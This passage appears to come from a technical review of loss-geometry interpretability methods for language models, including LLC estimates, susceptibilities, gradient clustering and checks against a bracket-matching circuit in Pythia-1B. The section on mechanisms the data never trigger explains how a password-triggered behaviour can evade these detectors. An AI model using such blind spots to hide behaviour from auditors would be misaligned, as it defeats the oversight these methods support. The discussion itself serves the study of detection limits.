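A gradient has one number per weight, so it separates many effects that a head's susceptibility combines. Michaud and colleagues used gradients to look for what they call quanta, indivisible units of knowledge or skill that a network has either learned or not. In their model of scaling, networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequency of the kth quantum is proportional to 1/k^(α+1). If every quantum lowers the loss equally when it applies, the reducible loss left after a network learns n quanta is proportional to 1/n^α, a smooth power law.

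"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" searched for quanta in a language model using 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model it studied predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, or a probability above 90 per cent. It computed the gradient of each token's loss with respect to the weights and scaled it to length one. It then grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions, on the reasoning that predictions made by the same module should depend on the same weights in similar ways.

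With 400 clusters, many but not all were coherent. Most involved predicting a single token, usually for a consistent reason, but one grouped different numbers that continue a sequence. Gordon and colleagues say that this method would be formally related to clustering by susceptibilities if the loss had no degenerate directions. Real networks have many such directions, including those from symmetries that leave their outputs unchanged, so the two methods can group tokens differently.

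The methods differ both in how much they record about a token and in how many groups it can join.

| Method | What it records for each token | Groups a token can join |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering loss curves | One loss per checkpoint | One |
| POLCA | One curve per direction | One per direction |
| Clustering susceptibilities | One number per head, at one checkpoint | One |
| Clustering gradients | One number per weight, at one checkpoint | One |

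In the earlier two-weight example, the slopes of −3 and +3 are separate entries in the token's gradient, so they don't cancel. But that gradient is at 45 degrees to the gradient of a token whose only slope is −3 in the first weight, and at the same angle to that of a token whose only slope is +3 in the second. The clustering still has to assign the token to one cluster. Michaud and colleagues call their assumption of one quantum per token "likely unrealistic", and their comparison across model sizes suggests that it fails for most tokens.

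Limiting the analysis to confident, correct predictions narrows the search further. Losses near zero are by far the most common in the Pythia models, but most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats. The analysis therefore excludes the tokens on which the models still have most to learn. It may also exclude many cases in which mechanisms favour different continuations, because the model is more likely to be uncertain then.

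## Patterns too rare or too faint for the estimator

Clustering can only sort signal that is present in the measurements, and a rare pattern may contribute almost none. LLC estimates and susceptibilities both rely on SGLD, which samples weights according to the average loss, and a pattern that occurs once in a million tokens barely changes that average. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) studied how much of the data such a sampler is sensitive to. They first split text into patterns of different strengths, called modes.

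### Modes and the effective distribution

A mode links a group of contexts to a group of continuations. Gordon and colleagues give a small example about what follows a full stop. One context always leads to a capitalised word, another always leads to a new line, and a third can lead to either. If the odds in the third context are even, the probabilities are:

| Continuation | Context that requires a capital | Context that requires a new line | Ambiguous context |
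|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| New line | 0 | 1 | ½ |

We find the modes by multiplying each column by the square root of its context's probability and applying singular value decomposition. This writes the scaled table as a sum of modes. Each mode is a simpler table, the product of a list of context weights and a list of continuation weights, and its singular value is its strength. If the three contexts are equally common, there are two modes. The first, with a singular value of 0.71, links all three contexts to both continuations equally. The second, with a singular value of 0.58, contrasts the two unambiguous contexts with each other and the two continuations with each other, and gives the ambiguous context no weight.

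Dropping the weak modes leaves what Chen and Murfet call the effective distribution, which is the closest distribution to the true one, measured by KL divergence, that the remaining modes can express. If only the stronger mode remains in the example, a capital and a new line each have probability ½ after every context, which preserves their overall frequencies but loses the differences between contexts.

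A mode can be weak because it is rare or because it is faint. Suppose each unambiguous context has probability p and leads to its preferred continuation with probability ½ + d. The singular value of the contrast is then 2d√p. It falls from 0.58 to 0.01 if each context occurs only once in 10,000, and to 0.06 if the contexts stay common but the preference is only 55 to 45.

The simplest mode is an absolute bigram, a context and a continuation that occur only together. Its singular value is the square root of the pair's probability. If a hundred equally rare contexts all lead to one continuation that occurs nowhere else, they form a single mode whose singular value is ten times what each context would produce alone.

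Chen and Murfet also extracted modes from samples of the Pile. One mode links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the word "to", and others predict closing brackets or new lines. These examples illustrate the idea but do not rank real patterns by strength, because the calculation did not weight contexts by frequency and left out the rarest ones.

### What the LLC estimate cannot tell apart

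The main theorem compares two LLC estimates at the same checkpoint, one based on the true distribution and the other on the effective distribution. It has two main conditions, which must hold everywhere the sampler goes. The gradients of the two average losses must differ by less than A, and the losses themselves by less than B. With a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by at most about

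nβ · Q · A / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβ · B.

As before, γ is the stiffness of the sampler's spring and nβ is the weight on the loss. Q is the most the loss can change per unit of distance in weight space. M, the gradient's Lipschitz constant, is the most the gradient can change per unit of distance.

In the proof, two SGLD chains start at the checkpoint and receive identical random noise. One follows the true loss and the other the effective loss. At every step, the difference between the two losses' gradients pushes the chains apart by an amount proportional to A, while the spring pulls them back together. The gradient also changes between the chains' positions, which could widen the gap in proportion to M. The gap therefore never exceeds A/(γ/nβ − M). Multiplying by Q converts this distance into a difference in loss, and multiplying by nβ then gives LLC units. The last term covers the difference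 between the two loss functions, once at the sampled weights and once at the checkpoint.

For Pythia-6.9B, Chen and Murfet used nβ = 10 and γ = 300, and gradient norms from other large training runs suggest that Q is below 10. If M were 20, the two estimates would differ by at most 10A + 20B. Suppose the dropped patterns affect one context in 10,000, where the gradients differ by at most 100 and the losses by at most 10 nats. Then A is at most 0.01 and B is at most 0.001, so the estimates differ by at most 0.12. A single direction that the loss fully constrains contributes 0.5, so a difference of 0.12 would be very hard to notice. But truncation drops a whole tail of weak modes at once, and rare patterns can together make up a large part of a text, so A and B are not necessarily small.

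Chen and Murfet expect A to be small because a network has limited capacity for memorising rare phrases and tends to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. Their argument that B is small is looser, since it treats every dropped mode as an absolute bigram. They also see an advantage in the estimator's insensitivity. LLC theory assumes that the checkpoint is a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely for a language model. The checkpoint is more plausibly a minimum of the effective loss, which includes only the patterns the model has learned, and this might explain why LLC estimates work as well as they do.

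### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem requires M to be smaller than γ/(nβ). Otherwise, the spring might not hold the two chains together. The table gives this limit for several settings researchers have used and one adjustment Chen and Murfet suggest.

| Model and use | nβ | γ | M must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-million-parameter model, susceptibilities | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Pythia-6.9B, LLC | 10 | 300 | 30 |
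| Pythia-14M, susceptibilities | 3 | 300 | 100 |
| Pythia-6.9B, with nβ halved and γ doubled | 5 | 600 | 120 |

The one measured value they cite comes from a ResNet, an image-recognition network, with 270,000 parameters. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, which is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction, was about 150. M cannot be smaller than this eigenvalue, so a language model with similar curvature would fail the condition in every row, including the adjusted one.

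Chen and Murfet found no estimates of Hessian eigenvalues for large transformers, but such estimates now exist. *HessFormer* (2025) introduced a tool for models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extended the approach to about 100 billion. Researchers could therefore check the condition directly. The condition may be harder to meet late in training, since Rofin and colleagues link a falling learning rate to higher curvature. Researchers would also need to measure curvature away from the checkpoint as well as at it, because Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampler settings move each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size.

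The condition also limits the theorem to cases where the estimated LLC is far from the exact LLC. For a quadratic loss, as in the toy network, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ · μ/(μ + γ/nβ) to the estimate. If every curvature is below γ/nβ, every direction contributes less than half of its true value of ½.

Even if the condition fails, the conclusion may still be true. The proof allows for any change in the gradient to drive the chains apart, but where the loss curves upwards, it pulls them together. In a direction with upward curvature μ, the gap is at most A/(γ/nβ + μ), so a curvature of 150 would make the two estimates harder to tell apart. The conclusion is at risk where downward curvature is stronger than γ/nβ, because the loss then separates the chains faster than the spring can bring them back. This could happen in practice, since Granziol and Juarev report extremely large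 negative eigenvalues for a model with 120 billion parameters. But their method estimates curvature from small differences between gradients, which amplifies rounding errors.

### Temperature as a resolution setting

In SGLD, β is the inverse temperature. Raising nβ keeps the sampled weights closer to the lowest loss, just as cooling a physical system keeps it closer to its lowest-energy states. It also raises the theorem's bound, so keeping the two estimates equally hard to distinguish requires a smaller A and B, and therefore dropping fewer modes. Chen and Murfet therefore describe inverse temperature as setting the resolution at which the LLC measures the loss.

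The formula for a single direction shows the same effect. Ji and colleagues explain that a direction counts almost fully once its curvature is well above γ/nβ. Suppose a weight matters only in a fraction p of contexts, where moving it by d raises the loss by 1,250d². Its curvature in the average loss is then 2,500p. With γ = 300, the estimator counts the following shares of the weight's full contribution of ½.

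| Frequency of the pattern | Curvature | Share counted at nβ = 10 | Share counted at nβ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25 | 45% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.008% | 0.8% |

A pattern that is a hundred times rarer needs an nβ a hundred times higher to count equally.

The original theory recommends β = 1/log n, which gives an nβ of about 72,000 for a million samples. Researchers use much lower values because the sampler works better with them. At high nβ, SGLD becomes unstable in sharply curved directions unless its steps are very small, and small steps require longer chains. At nβ = 1,000, the theorem would also require M to be below 0.3. Chen and Murfet note that little research has examined how temperature affects the estimates, apart from the search for workable settings.

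Gordon and colleagues tested one extreme, nβ = 0, on Pythia-14M. The sampler then adds Gaussian noise to the weights without using the loss, although the susceptibility still compares losses at the resulting weights. The number of clusters fell from 510 to 288, and the clusters were smaller and less varied. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated, nor did the brackets that begin opening and closing HTML tags.

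At the usual settings, γ/nβ is 100, so the loss should noticeably affect the samples only in directions whose curvature is on the order of 100. The large difference between the two runs suggests that Pythia-14M has such directions, in which case M may well exceed its limit of 100. Sampling noise could also explain part of the difference.

### From the LLC to susceptibilities

Chen and Murfet's theorem does not cover susceptibilities. A susceptibility is a covariance, so an extension would have to bound products of losses as well as their averages. It would also have to cover chains that move only one component, and limit how steep the loss on a single token can be, since that loss may be far steeper than the average loss. The hardest part is handling rare tokens, because the average loss gives them almost no weight, whereas a susceptibility uses a rare token's loss at full size.

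The earlier formula for a token's susceptibility vector, a weighted sum of responses to pairs of patterns, makes this clearer. For a component C, the response to context pattern α and continuation pattern β is

χ_αβ = −Cov[φ_C, Φ_αβ],

where Φ_αβ adds up the model's losses over all contexts and continuations, weighted by the contexts' probabilities and by how strongly each pair follows the two patterns. The weight of each response in a token's own sum is called a propensity, and it depends only on the data. In the full-stop example, the context patterns are "all contexts" and the contrast between the unambiguous ones, and the continuation patterns are "either continuation" and the contrast between the two. The propensities are:

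| Token in its context | All contexts, either continuation | All contexts, continuation contrast | Context contrast, either continuation | Both contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital where required | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Capital where optional | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| New line where required | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| New line where optional | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

A required capital and an optional one differ only in the two columns that involve the context contrast. If the model has not learned that contrast, its responses to those columns are close to zero, and the two tokens have nearly the same susceptibilities. This is because a model that makes the same predictions in both contexts, at every weight setting the sampler visits, also has the same loss on a capital in both.

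Gordon and colleagues conclude that a model separates tokens according to the modes it has learned. If two tokens look alike, it is less safe to infer that the model doesn't distinguish them, because a component's response can be zero even when the component is plainly at work, as in the earlier toy network.

Rarity alone does not make a token's susceptibility small. For an absolute bigram with probability q, the propensity is 1/√q and the response is √q times the response to the pair's own loss, so the factors of √q cancel. Rarity matters through the observable φ_C, which measures the average loss. Moving weights that handle only a rare pattern hardly changes φ_C. If those weights also handle common patterns, moving them changes φ_C substantially, and the covariance can be large.

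The weight in the temperature example is dedicated in this way. At nβ = 10, its susceptibility to a token in the relevant contexts, multiplied by (nβ)² as in the toy network, is about −10 when the pattern occurs once in 100 contexts. It shrinks to −0.34 at once in 10,000 and to −0.003 at once in a million. Susceptibilities are therefore most likely to miss a rare mechanism that has its own weights.

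Clustering also limits how rare a detectable pattern can be. Gordon and colleagues used 780,000 tokens and a minimum cluster size of 20, so a pattern had to occur about once in 39,000 tokens to have a good chance of forming a cluster. In a group of exactly 20, at least 26 of each member's 45 nearest neighbours would lie outside the group, which makes the group harder to recognise as separate.

### Mechanisms that the data never trigger

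Some mechanisms respond only to inputs that the data do not contain. Suppose a model behaves differently after a particular password. The susceptibility matrix has one row for each token in the probe set, the text on which researchers measure the responses. If the password is not in that text, no row shows the mechanism, and neither does a loss curve on the same text. If the password is also missing from the text that guides the sampler, weights that serve only this mechanism can move without changing the measured average loss, so they add nothing to the LLC estimate.

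Researchers can add probe data for such patterns. *Patterning* combines per-token susceptibilities to calculate the response to any change in the data, so anyone who can write examples of a pattern can compute the response to it. The calculation requires the loss on the new examples at every sampled weight setting. For Pythia-14M, with 400 draws for each of 32 components and 400 for the whole model, that is 13,200 settings. This takes fairly little compute if the draws were saved, but otherwise researchers have to repeat the sampling.

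But new rows may not be enough. If a mechanism has its own weights and its trigger never occurs in the sampler's text, φ_C doesn't respond to those weights, and the mechanism doesn't appear even in the new rows. The examples must also appear in the sampler's text often enough to affect the average loss. Adding them changes the distribution of sampled weights, and therefore the susceptibilities of other tokens.

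The larger drawback is that someone has to suspect the pattern first, which gives up part of the advantage of starting without a task. Even suspecting the right ability may not be enough, as Park, Okawa and colleagues found with small image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024). They trained diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether the models could produce small blue ones, which were missing from the training data.

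With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. The researchers also strengthened the "blue" part of the model's internal representation and, separately, exaggerated the colour values in the prompt. Each method worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. The researchers conclude that the models had the ability by then but had not learned to connect ordinary prompts to it. Neither method worked at earlier checkpoints, and both began to work at about the same time, which suggests that the methods did not supply the ability themselves.

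In a test with photographs of faces, a model did not learn to produce women with hats from ordinary prompts within 2 million steps, but changing its internal representation made it produce them from about 500,000 steps onward. Park and colleagues report that neither the loss nor the accuracy curve of one of their circle models showed when it learned to vary size and colour independently.

These were small models trained mostly on artificial images, and the researchers did not measure susceptibilities. Still, the experiments show a difficulty with adding probe data. Someone who suspected the model could draw small blue circles and added the ordinary prompt to the probe set would probably have dated the ability about 2,000 steps too late, and in some runs would have missed it. Exaggerated prompts might have revealed it, but someone would have had to think of trying them.

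Researchers can also widen the probe set by sampling more text, even if they don't suspect a particular pattern. For a pattern that occurs once in a million tokens, they would need 20 million tokens to expect 20 examples, about 26 times as many tokens as Gordon and colleagues used. Sampling more ordinary text would not help them find a trigger that never occurs in it.

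## Checking the methods against mechanisms found by other means

We need a method's recall to know how many mechanisms it misses, because a list of the ways it can miss one doesn't give the number. Recall, also called task-agnostic coverage, is the share of the real mechanisms that the method finds, while precision is the share of its findings that are real. If a model contained 2,000 mechanisms and a method returned 500 groups of tokens, 450 of which each corresponded to a different mechanism, the method's precision would be 90 per cent and its recall 22.5 per cent.

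Researchers can estimate precision by inspecting what a method returns, as Gordon and colleagues did with a random sample of 30 clusters. Estimating recall requires a list of everything the method should have returned, and nobody has such a list for a trained language model. Researchers also don't agree on what counts as one mechanism, so an induction circuit could be listed as one or as several. Attention heads also exchange roles during training, so a list that is right for one checkpoint may be wrong for the next.

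Researchers can sometimes estimate the total number of mechanisms from two incomplete lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If two methods each found 100 mechanisms and had 50 in common, the estimated total would be 100 × 100 / 50 = 200, and each method's estimated recall would be 50 per cent. This works only if the two methods are independent. If both tend to find strong, frequent mechanisms, their lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low.

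The remaining option is to test a method on mechanisms that researchers have established in other ways. Baker and colleagues did this when they recovered the induction circuit, but their test covered essentially one mechanism.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues studied one behaviour for which they had a more detailed reference solution. They gave Pythia-1B artificial strings of nested brackets, usually of four types, and scored its predictions wherever the next token was a closing bracket. A simple algorithm solves this task by keeping a stack of the brackets that are still open. It adds each opening bracket to the top, removes the top one when it closes, and predicts the partner of the top bracket. The researchers therefore knew exactly which quantities to look for inside the network.

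Pythia-1B is only moderately good at predicting the correct closing bracket, which was its top prediction at 59.5 per cent of the scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP block, or 144 components in all. The team ablated each component, then started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until the model had recovered 80 per cent of the contrast, the difference in logits between the correct closing bracket and a wrong one. With further tests of attention and internal activations, they assigned roles to 26 components. The first layer encodes the current bracket, and early MLP blocks and three heads update the stack. Later heads read which type of bracket has to be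 closed, an MLP block turns that type into a closing bracket, and the last three MLP blocks adjust the prediction. The team did not use loss geometry to find this circuit, so it can serve as an independent check on methods that do.

The evidence for the circuit is good. Removing the 24 directions that encode the stack from the early components lowered accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random sets of 24 left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. But the team's account of the circuit is incomplete. When they kept only the directions they could name, the model retained 76 per cent of the contrast, and adding 64 unnamed directions per component raised this to 92 per cent.

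The key also depends on the type of ablation. Setting the outputs of all eight first-layer heads to zero lowered the contrast by 1.78, about half its original value. Replacing them with their average output at each position lowered it by only 0.14. On these artificial strings, most of what the heads supply is apparently the same from one string to the next.

### The Fisher trace and the direction count

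For each component c, Ji and colleagues moved only that component's weights and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the checkpoint:

K_c(u) = E_x[ KL( p₀(· | x) ‖ p_u(· | x) ) ].

Here u is the displacement, in units of the typical size of the weights in each matrix, and p₀ and p_u are the model's predictions before and after it. K_c compares p_u with p₀ rather than with the true next token, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of K_c, as the theory behind the LLC requires.

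For small displacements K_c(u) ≈ ½ · uᵀF_c u, where F_c is the Fisher information matrix of the component. Its eigenvalues μ_i are the curvatures in different directions. The team summarised them in two ways. The Fisher trace,

A_c = ½ · Σ μ_i,

adds up the curvature. If every weight receives independent noise of standard deviation r, then K_c rises by about r² · A_c on average. The other summary is a soft count of constrained directions,

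q_c = ½ · Σ τr²μ_i / (1 + τr²μ_i),

which is the quadratic part of the LLC estimate, with τ in the role of nβ and 1/r² in the role of γ. As before, a direction counts almost fully only if its curvature is well above a cut-off, here 1/(τr²). The two summaries can come apart completely.

| Curvatures of the component | Fisher trace | Count at τr² = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One direction with curvature 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
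| One direction with curvature 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 100 directions with curvature 1 | 50 | 50 |

In Pythia-1B, the number of constrained directions is only meaningful relative to a chosen cut-off, because the curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude without a gap. Over much of the range, raising τr² tenfold multiplied the count by about four.

### Agreement at the end of training

Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC of every component on the bracket strings at the final checkpoint, then compared how the components ranked by LLC and by ablation effect. The rank correlation was 0.64 over all 144 components, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLP blocks. At the settings they used, the LLC estimate ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (0.997), so sampling added almost nothing to a direct measurement of curvature.

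Recall is the share of circuit components that a measure picks out, and a correlation with ablation effects does not measure it directly. The published Fisher traces allow a rough check, because they cover the 26 circuit components and seven randomly chosen controls. If we pair every circuit head with every control head, the circuit head has the larger trace in about two thirds of the pairs. The figure for MLP blocks is 80 per cent, and chance would give half in both cases. These figures are very uncertain because there are only five control heads and two control MLP blocks. They suggest that a high trace is some evidence that a component belongs to the circuit, but far from a reliable test.

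The LLC estimate and ablation mostly stopped agreeing on natural text. At 177 closing brackets in natural contexts, their correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads alone it was −0.18. The circuit does operate on these brackets, since removing the stack directions lowered accuracy on them from 83.6 to 58.2 per cent. Reducing each component's output by only 1 per cent still gave a correlation of just 0.19, so the severity of full ablation does not explain the disagreement.

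However, the result depends heavily on how one measures distance in weight space, so it partly reflects the choice of coordinates, as with the rescaled toy network. The main estimates used noise proportional to the typical size of the weights. When the team gave every weight noise of the same absolute size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. This changed both the overall size of the noise and its distribution over the weights, so it isn't clear which of the two raised the correlations.

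All of these conditions favour the method. Even on natural text, the team measured geometry only at closing brackets, so they had already chosen the behaviour to look for. A method without a task would average over all tokens, and brackets would make up a tiny part of that average. The natural-text figures are a better guide than the 0.64 to how such a method would perform, but they are probably still optimistic.

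### Agreement over the course of training

Developmental methods depend more on changes between checkpoints. For each component, Ji and colleagues correlated changes in the Fisher trace between consecutive checkpoints with changes in the ablation effect, controlling for the model's loss, weight size and training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation.

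Much of this correlation reflects a trend shared by the whole model. The traces of all components fell during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and rose again late. When the team replaced each component's own ablation effect with the median effect over all components, the correlation was still 0.50. With the effect of a randomly chosen other component, it was 0.26. A component's trace correlated more strongly with its own ablation effect than with another component's in 82 per cent of cases, so the trace does carry some information specific to the component. But a jump in the trace is much better evidence that something changed in the model than that it changed in that component.

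The team also built hybrid models that combined weights from two checkpoints, which let them divide each change in a component's trace among three sources. Weights later in the network accounted for 44 per cent, weights earlier in the network for 35 per cent, and the component's own weights for 21 per cent. The late rise in the trace came almost entirely from changes in the components' inputs. The components' own weights would have lowered the trace if they alone had changed.

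The direction count is more specific. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and at only 0.13 with that of the median component. But the correlation with the component's own effect was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the bracket circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that once a circuit component has formed, it grows by acting more strongly along directions that the loss already constrains. The first two rows of the table above show this step, in which the trace rises tenfold and the count stays the same. A researcher who used the count to follow the bracket circuit would have missed most of its growth.

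One measure did follow individual components closely. The team scaled a component's whole output slightly up or down and measured the curvature of K_c with respect to that scale. Changes in this curvature correlated with changes in the ablation effect at 0.97. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because scaling an output down by a few per cent is a small ablation. Once the team controlled for this measure, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation (0.07).

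All these comparisons use the 26 components that form the finished model's circuit. In a simpler version of the task with two types of brackets, the greedy search needed 24 components at step 1,000 and only 13 at the end, and three heads in layer 7 were useful at different times. Some of the 26 components may have been doing something else for much of training, which could lower their correlations.

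### Eight heads that matter as a group

The study tests for redundancy in the eight first-layer heads. At step 32,000, the intact model had a contrast of 3.55. Removing the heads one at a time lowered it by a total of 0.08, while removing all eight at once lowered it by 2.80. By the end of training, the intact model's contrast was 3.54, the separate effects added up to 1.33, and the joint effect had fallen to 1.56. The model therefore depended on individual heads very differently at two checkpoints with nearly the same contrast. Accuracy fluctuated between them, however, so this is not a clean case of change at constant performance.

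Ji and colleagues compared changes in the summed Fisher traces of the eight heads with changes in the effects of ablation. The correlation was 0.71 with the summed effects of removing single heads and 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together. The first correlation uses KL divergence to measure effects, and the second uses the difference in logits. When both use the difference in logits, the contrast is smaller, at 0.22 and 0.03, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Either way, the single-head measures gave no useful information about the group.

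Measuring the group as a whole may not be enough either. The joint LLC estimate for the eight heads rose from 1.07 at step 8,000 to 1.80 at step 32,000 and 3.90 at the end. The joint ablation effect rose from 1.38 to 2.80 and then fell to 1.56, so the two measures moved in opposite directions over the last and longest interval. Three checkpoints are too few for a firm conclusion.

The team had some success with pairs of components. They measured how much changing one component's output alters the network's response to the other, and compared this with the part of the effect of ablating both that the two single ablations do not explain. Over training, the correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new batches of strings for pairs within the circuit, and about 0.05 for control pairs. The signal is real but weak. The method also needs a list of pairs to measure, and the team used what they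 knew of the circuit to choose 43 of the 10,296 pairs in Pythia-1B.

### How far the sampler moves the weights

Both the LLC and susceptibilities are supposed to describe the neighbourhood of the trained model. Ji and colleagues checked whether SGLD stays in that neighbourhood. They defined a region in which the model still makes nearly the same predictions. Inside it, the average KL divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, accuracy changes by at most two points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size.

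They then ran SGLD on Pythia-1B with the standard settings of a public LLC library, γ = 100 and nβ = 636. They used five components and the full model, each at four checkpoints, with two chains of 160 steps. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region. With the smaller of two step sizes, the weights had typically moved by about three times their own size, and the average KL divergence was 1.56 nats.

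Most of the LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. The sampling chains had fine-tuned the model on the small batch of bracket strings, so its loss on that batch fell below the starting value. In a separate sweep over all the checkpoints, the team had used a much weaker spring to hold the chains near their starting weights. In that sweep, sampling the whole final model raised its loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

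A stiffer spring does not fix this, because keeping the chain inside the region takes a γ of about 700,000, and at that value the samples reflect the spring, with almost no influence from the loss. The team instead drew small random displacements directly, checked whether each one fell inside the region, and then weighted them by their loss.

These distances may not apply to published susceptibilities. Gordon and colleagues used a sampler that adapts its step size to each weight, and most of their results come from a model with 14 million parameters. But recording how far the draws move the weights and the predictions takes little extra work, and a susceptibility is hard to interpret without that information.

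Samples from far away can still contain information. When the 144 components at the final checkpoint were ranked by the far-moving sampler's response, all eight first-layer heads were in the top 23, where chance would put one or two. Across checkpoints, the same response correlated with how well the model represented the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket (0.46 after controls), and no local measure did. But for changes between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was only 0.02, so the 0.46 may reflect little more than two slow trends in the same direction.

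The study covers one model and one artificial task. The researchers repeated the trace measurements for 33 components on a fresh batch of strings and got nearly identical curves, so noise in the inputs is not the main worry. They tested whether loss geometry can be used to identify the right components once somebody has named the behaviour, but did not compute susceptibilities or cluster any tokens. A method that fails this test is unlikely to identify the behaviour by itself.

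### Clusters and autoencoder features

The broadest comparison for susceptibilities matches their clusters against sparse autoencoder features. No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used features that other researchers had extracted from three layers of Pythia-70M. They ran that model on up to 30 examples from each of their 510 clusters, with a window of 60 tokens around each target token. A feature counted as active on the target if its activation there was above 0.1 and in the top tenth for the window. It matched a cluster if it was active on the target in at least 80 per cent of the examples.

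Of the clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a matching feature. The matched features were specific, since nearly all were active on fewer than 5 per cent of tokens from other, randomly chosen clusters. This is decent evidence that many clusters correspond to something a different method also finds, and it is somewhat stronger because the comparison used a different model. The unmatched clusters are hard to interpret, because each might be an artefact, a pattern that Pythia-70M handles differently, or something real that autoencoders miss.

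These results concern only precision. Measuring recall would require knowing what share of autoencoder features have a matching cluster, but the comparison only looked for a feature to match each cluster. At most 259 of the three autoencoders' 98,304 features, or about 0.3 per cent, appear as matches. This figure doesn't measure recall, because the search stopped at the first suitable feature for each cluster, neighbouring layers may contain near-duplicates, and some features may hardly ever be active. However, the comparison doesn't rule out very low recall.

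The number of distinct matched features is even lower. Three clusters for the word "and" after commas or in lists all match one feature, and the clusters for four-space and eight-space indentation both match another. A feature that responds to every "and" would match any cluster of them, so a match shows that the two methods respond to the same tokens, not that they found the same mechanism.

One could easily measure the reverse rate by taking every feature that is active on at least 20 of the 780,000 tokens (20 being the minimum cluster size) and checking whether some cluster contains most of the tokens on which it is active. This would give recall only relative to the autoencoders, and the approximation errors of crosscoders suggest that autoencoders miss features too.

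The clusters contain 976 tokens on average, so together they hold about 498,000 of the 780,000. At least 36 per cent of tokens therefore belong to no cluster, and more if any clusters overlap. This doesn't translate into a share of mechanisms, since the leftover tokens could involve many mechanisms or few. The algorithm did miss at least one pattern that a person could see. In a map of the susceptibility vectors, Gordon and colleagues label a distinct group of full stops that end sentences in ordinary prose. Their list of clusters includes one for full stops that end mathematical sentences but none for these.

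### Why larger models gave fewer clusters

Larger models predict text better, and they have presumably learned more patterns. The clustering found fewer.

| Model | Clusters | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 410 |

Gordon and colleagues report that the clusters from larger models were coherent and that most of their patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. So precision seems to have held up while recall fell. If Pythia-410M responds to at least as many patterns as Pythia-14M, and each cluster corresponds to one pattern, its 241 clusters give a recall of at most 47 per cent relative to the smaller model's list.

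Besides the blurring effect of more modes, the team suggests that sampling is harder in larger weight spaces and that distances become noisier with more components. To see how strong the effect of distance could be, suppose every component adds independent noise of variance 1 to each token's vector, and a pattern shifts four components by 3 units each. The squared distance between two tokens then averages 2d if both follow the pattern, where d is the number of components, and 2d + 36 if only one does. With 32 components, the averages are 64 and 100, and the gap is more than twice the typical fluctuation of 16. With 410 components, they are 820 and 856, and the typical fluctuation is 57. The pattern is as strong as before, but a token's nearest neighbours are now mostly determined by chance.

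This cannot fully explain the decline, because the decline was not steady. Pythia-31M and Pythia-70M have the same number of components but differ by about 100 clusters. Pythia-160M has nearly three times as many components as Pythia-70M and yielded more clusters. Sampler settings also changed, with nβ at 3 for the four smaller models and 10 for the two largest.

Much of the information still seems to be present in the larger models' susceptibilities, where the groups from Pythia-14M stayed more cohesive than random ones. So the signal registers at least some of these patterns even where a fresh search fails to recover them. The difference matters for a method said to need no prior list of behaviours, because testing a known group is much easier than finding one. Dictionary learning, which the team proposes for larger models, would change the search but not the signal.

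### Colliding particles and connected lattices

Physical simulations allow another kind of check, because researchers know what a network has to compute. In one experiment, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer to predict how particles move in a box under gravity. The difficult part is working out collisions. To ask how the network responds to collisions, they reweighted the data,

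q_h(x) ∝ q(x) · exp( h · ψ(x) ),

where x is a state of the particles and ψ(x) is the total force of all collisions in it. Raising h makes states with strong collisions more common. To leading order, the susceptibility at h = 0 is

χ = −Cov_w[ φ_C(w), Cov_x[ ψ(x), ℓ(x, w) ] ],

with one covariance over sampled weights and another, inside it, over states. The component C was the set of all attention heads, which are the only parts of the network that pass information between particles.

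Early in training this susceptibility was positive, meaning that more collisions would have raised the expected loss from varying the heads. It then dropped quickly to a negative value as the network's error on colliding particles fell. The full model's susceptibility stayed flat throughout. So the researchers could detect the new ability with this method only when they restricted it to the right components.

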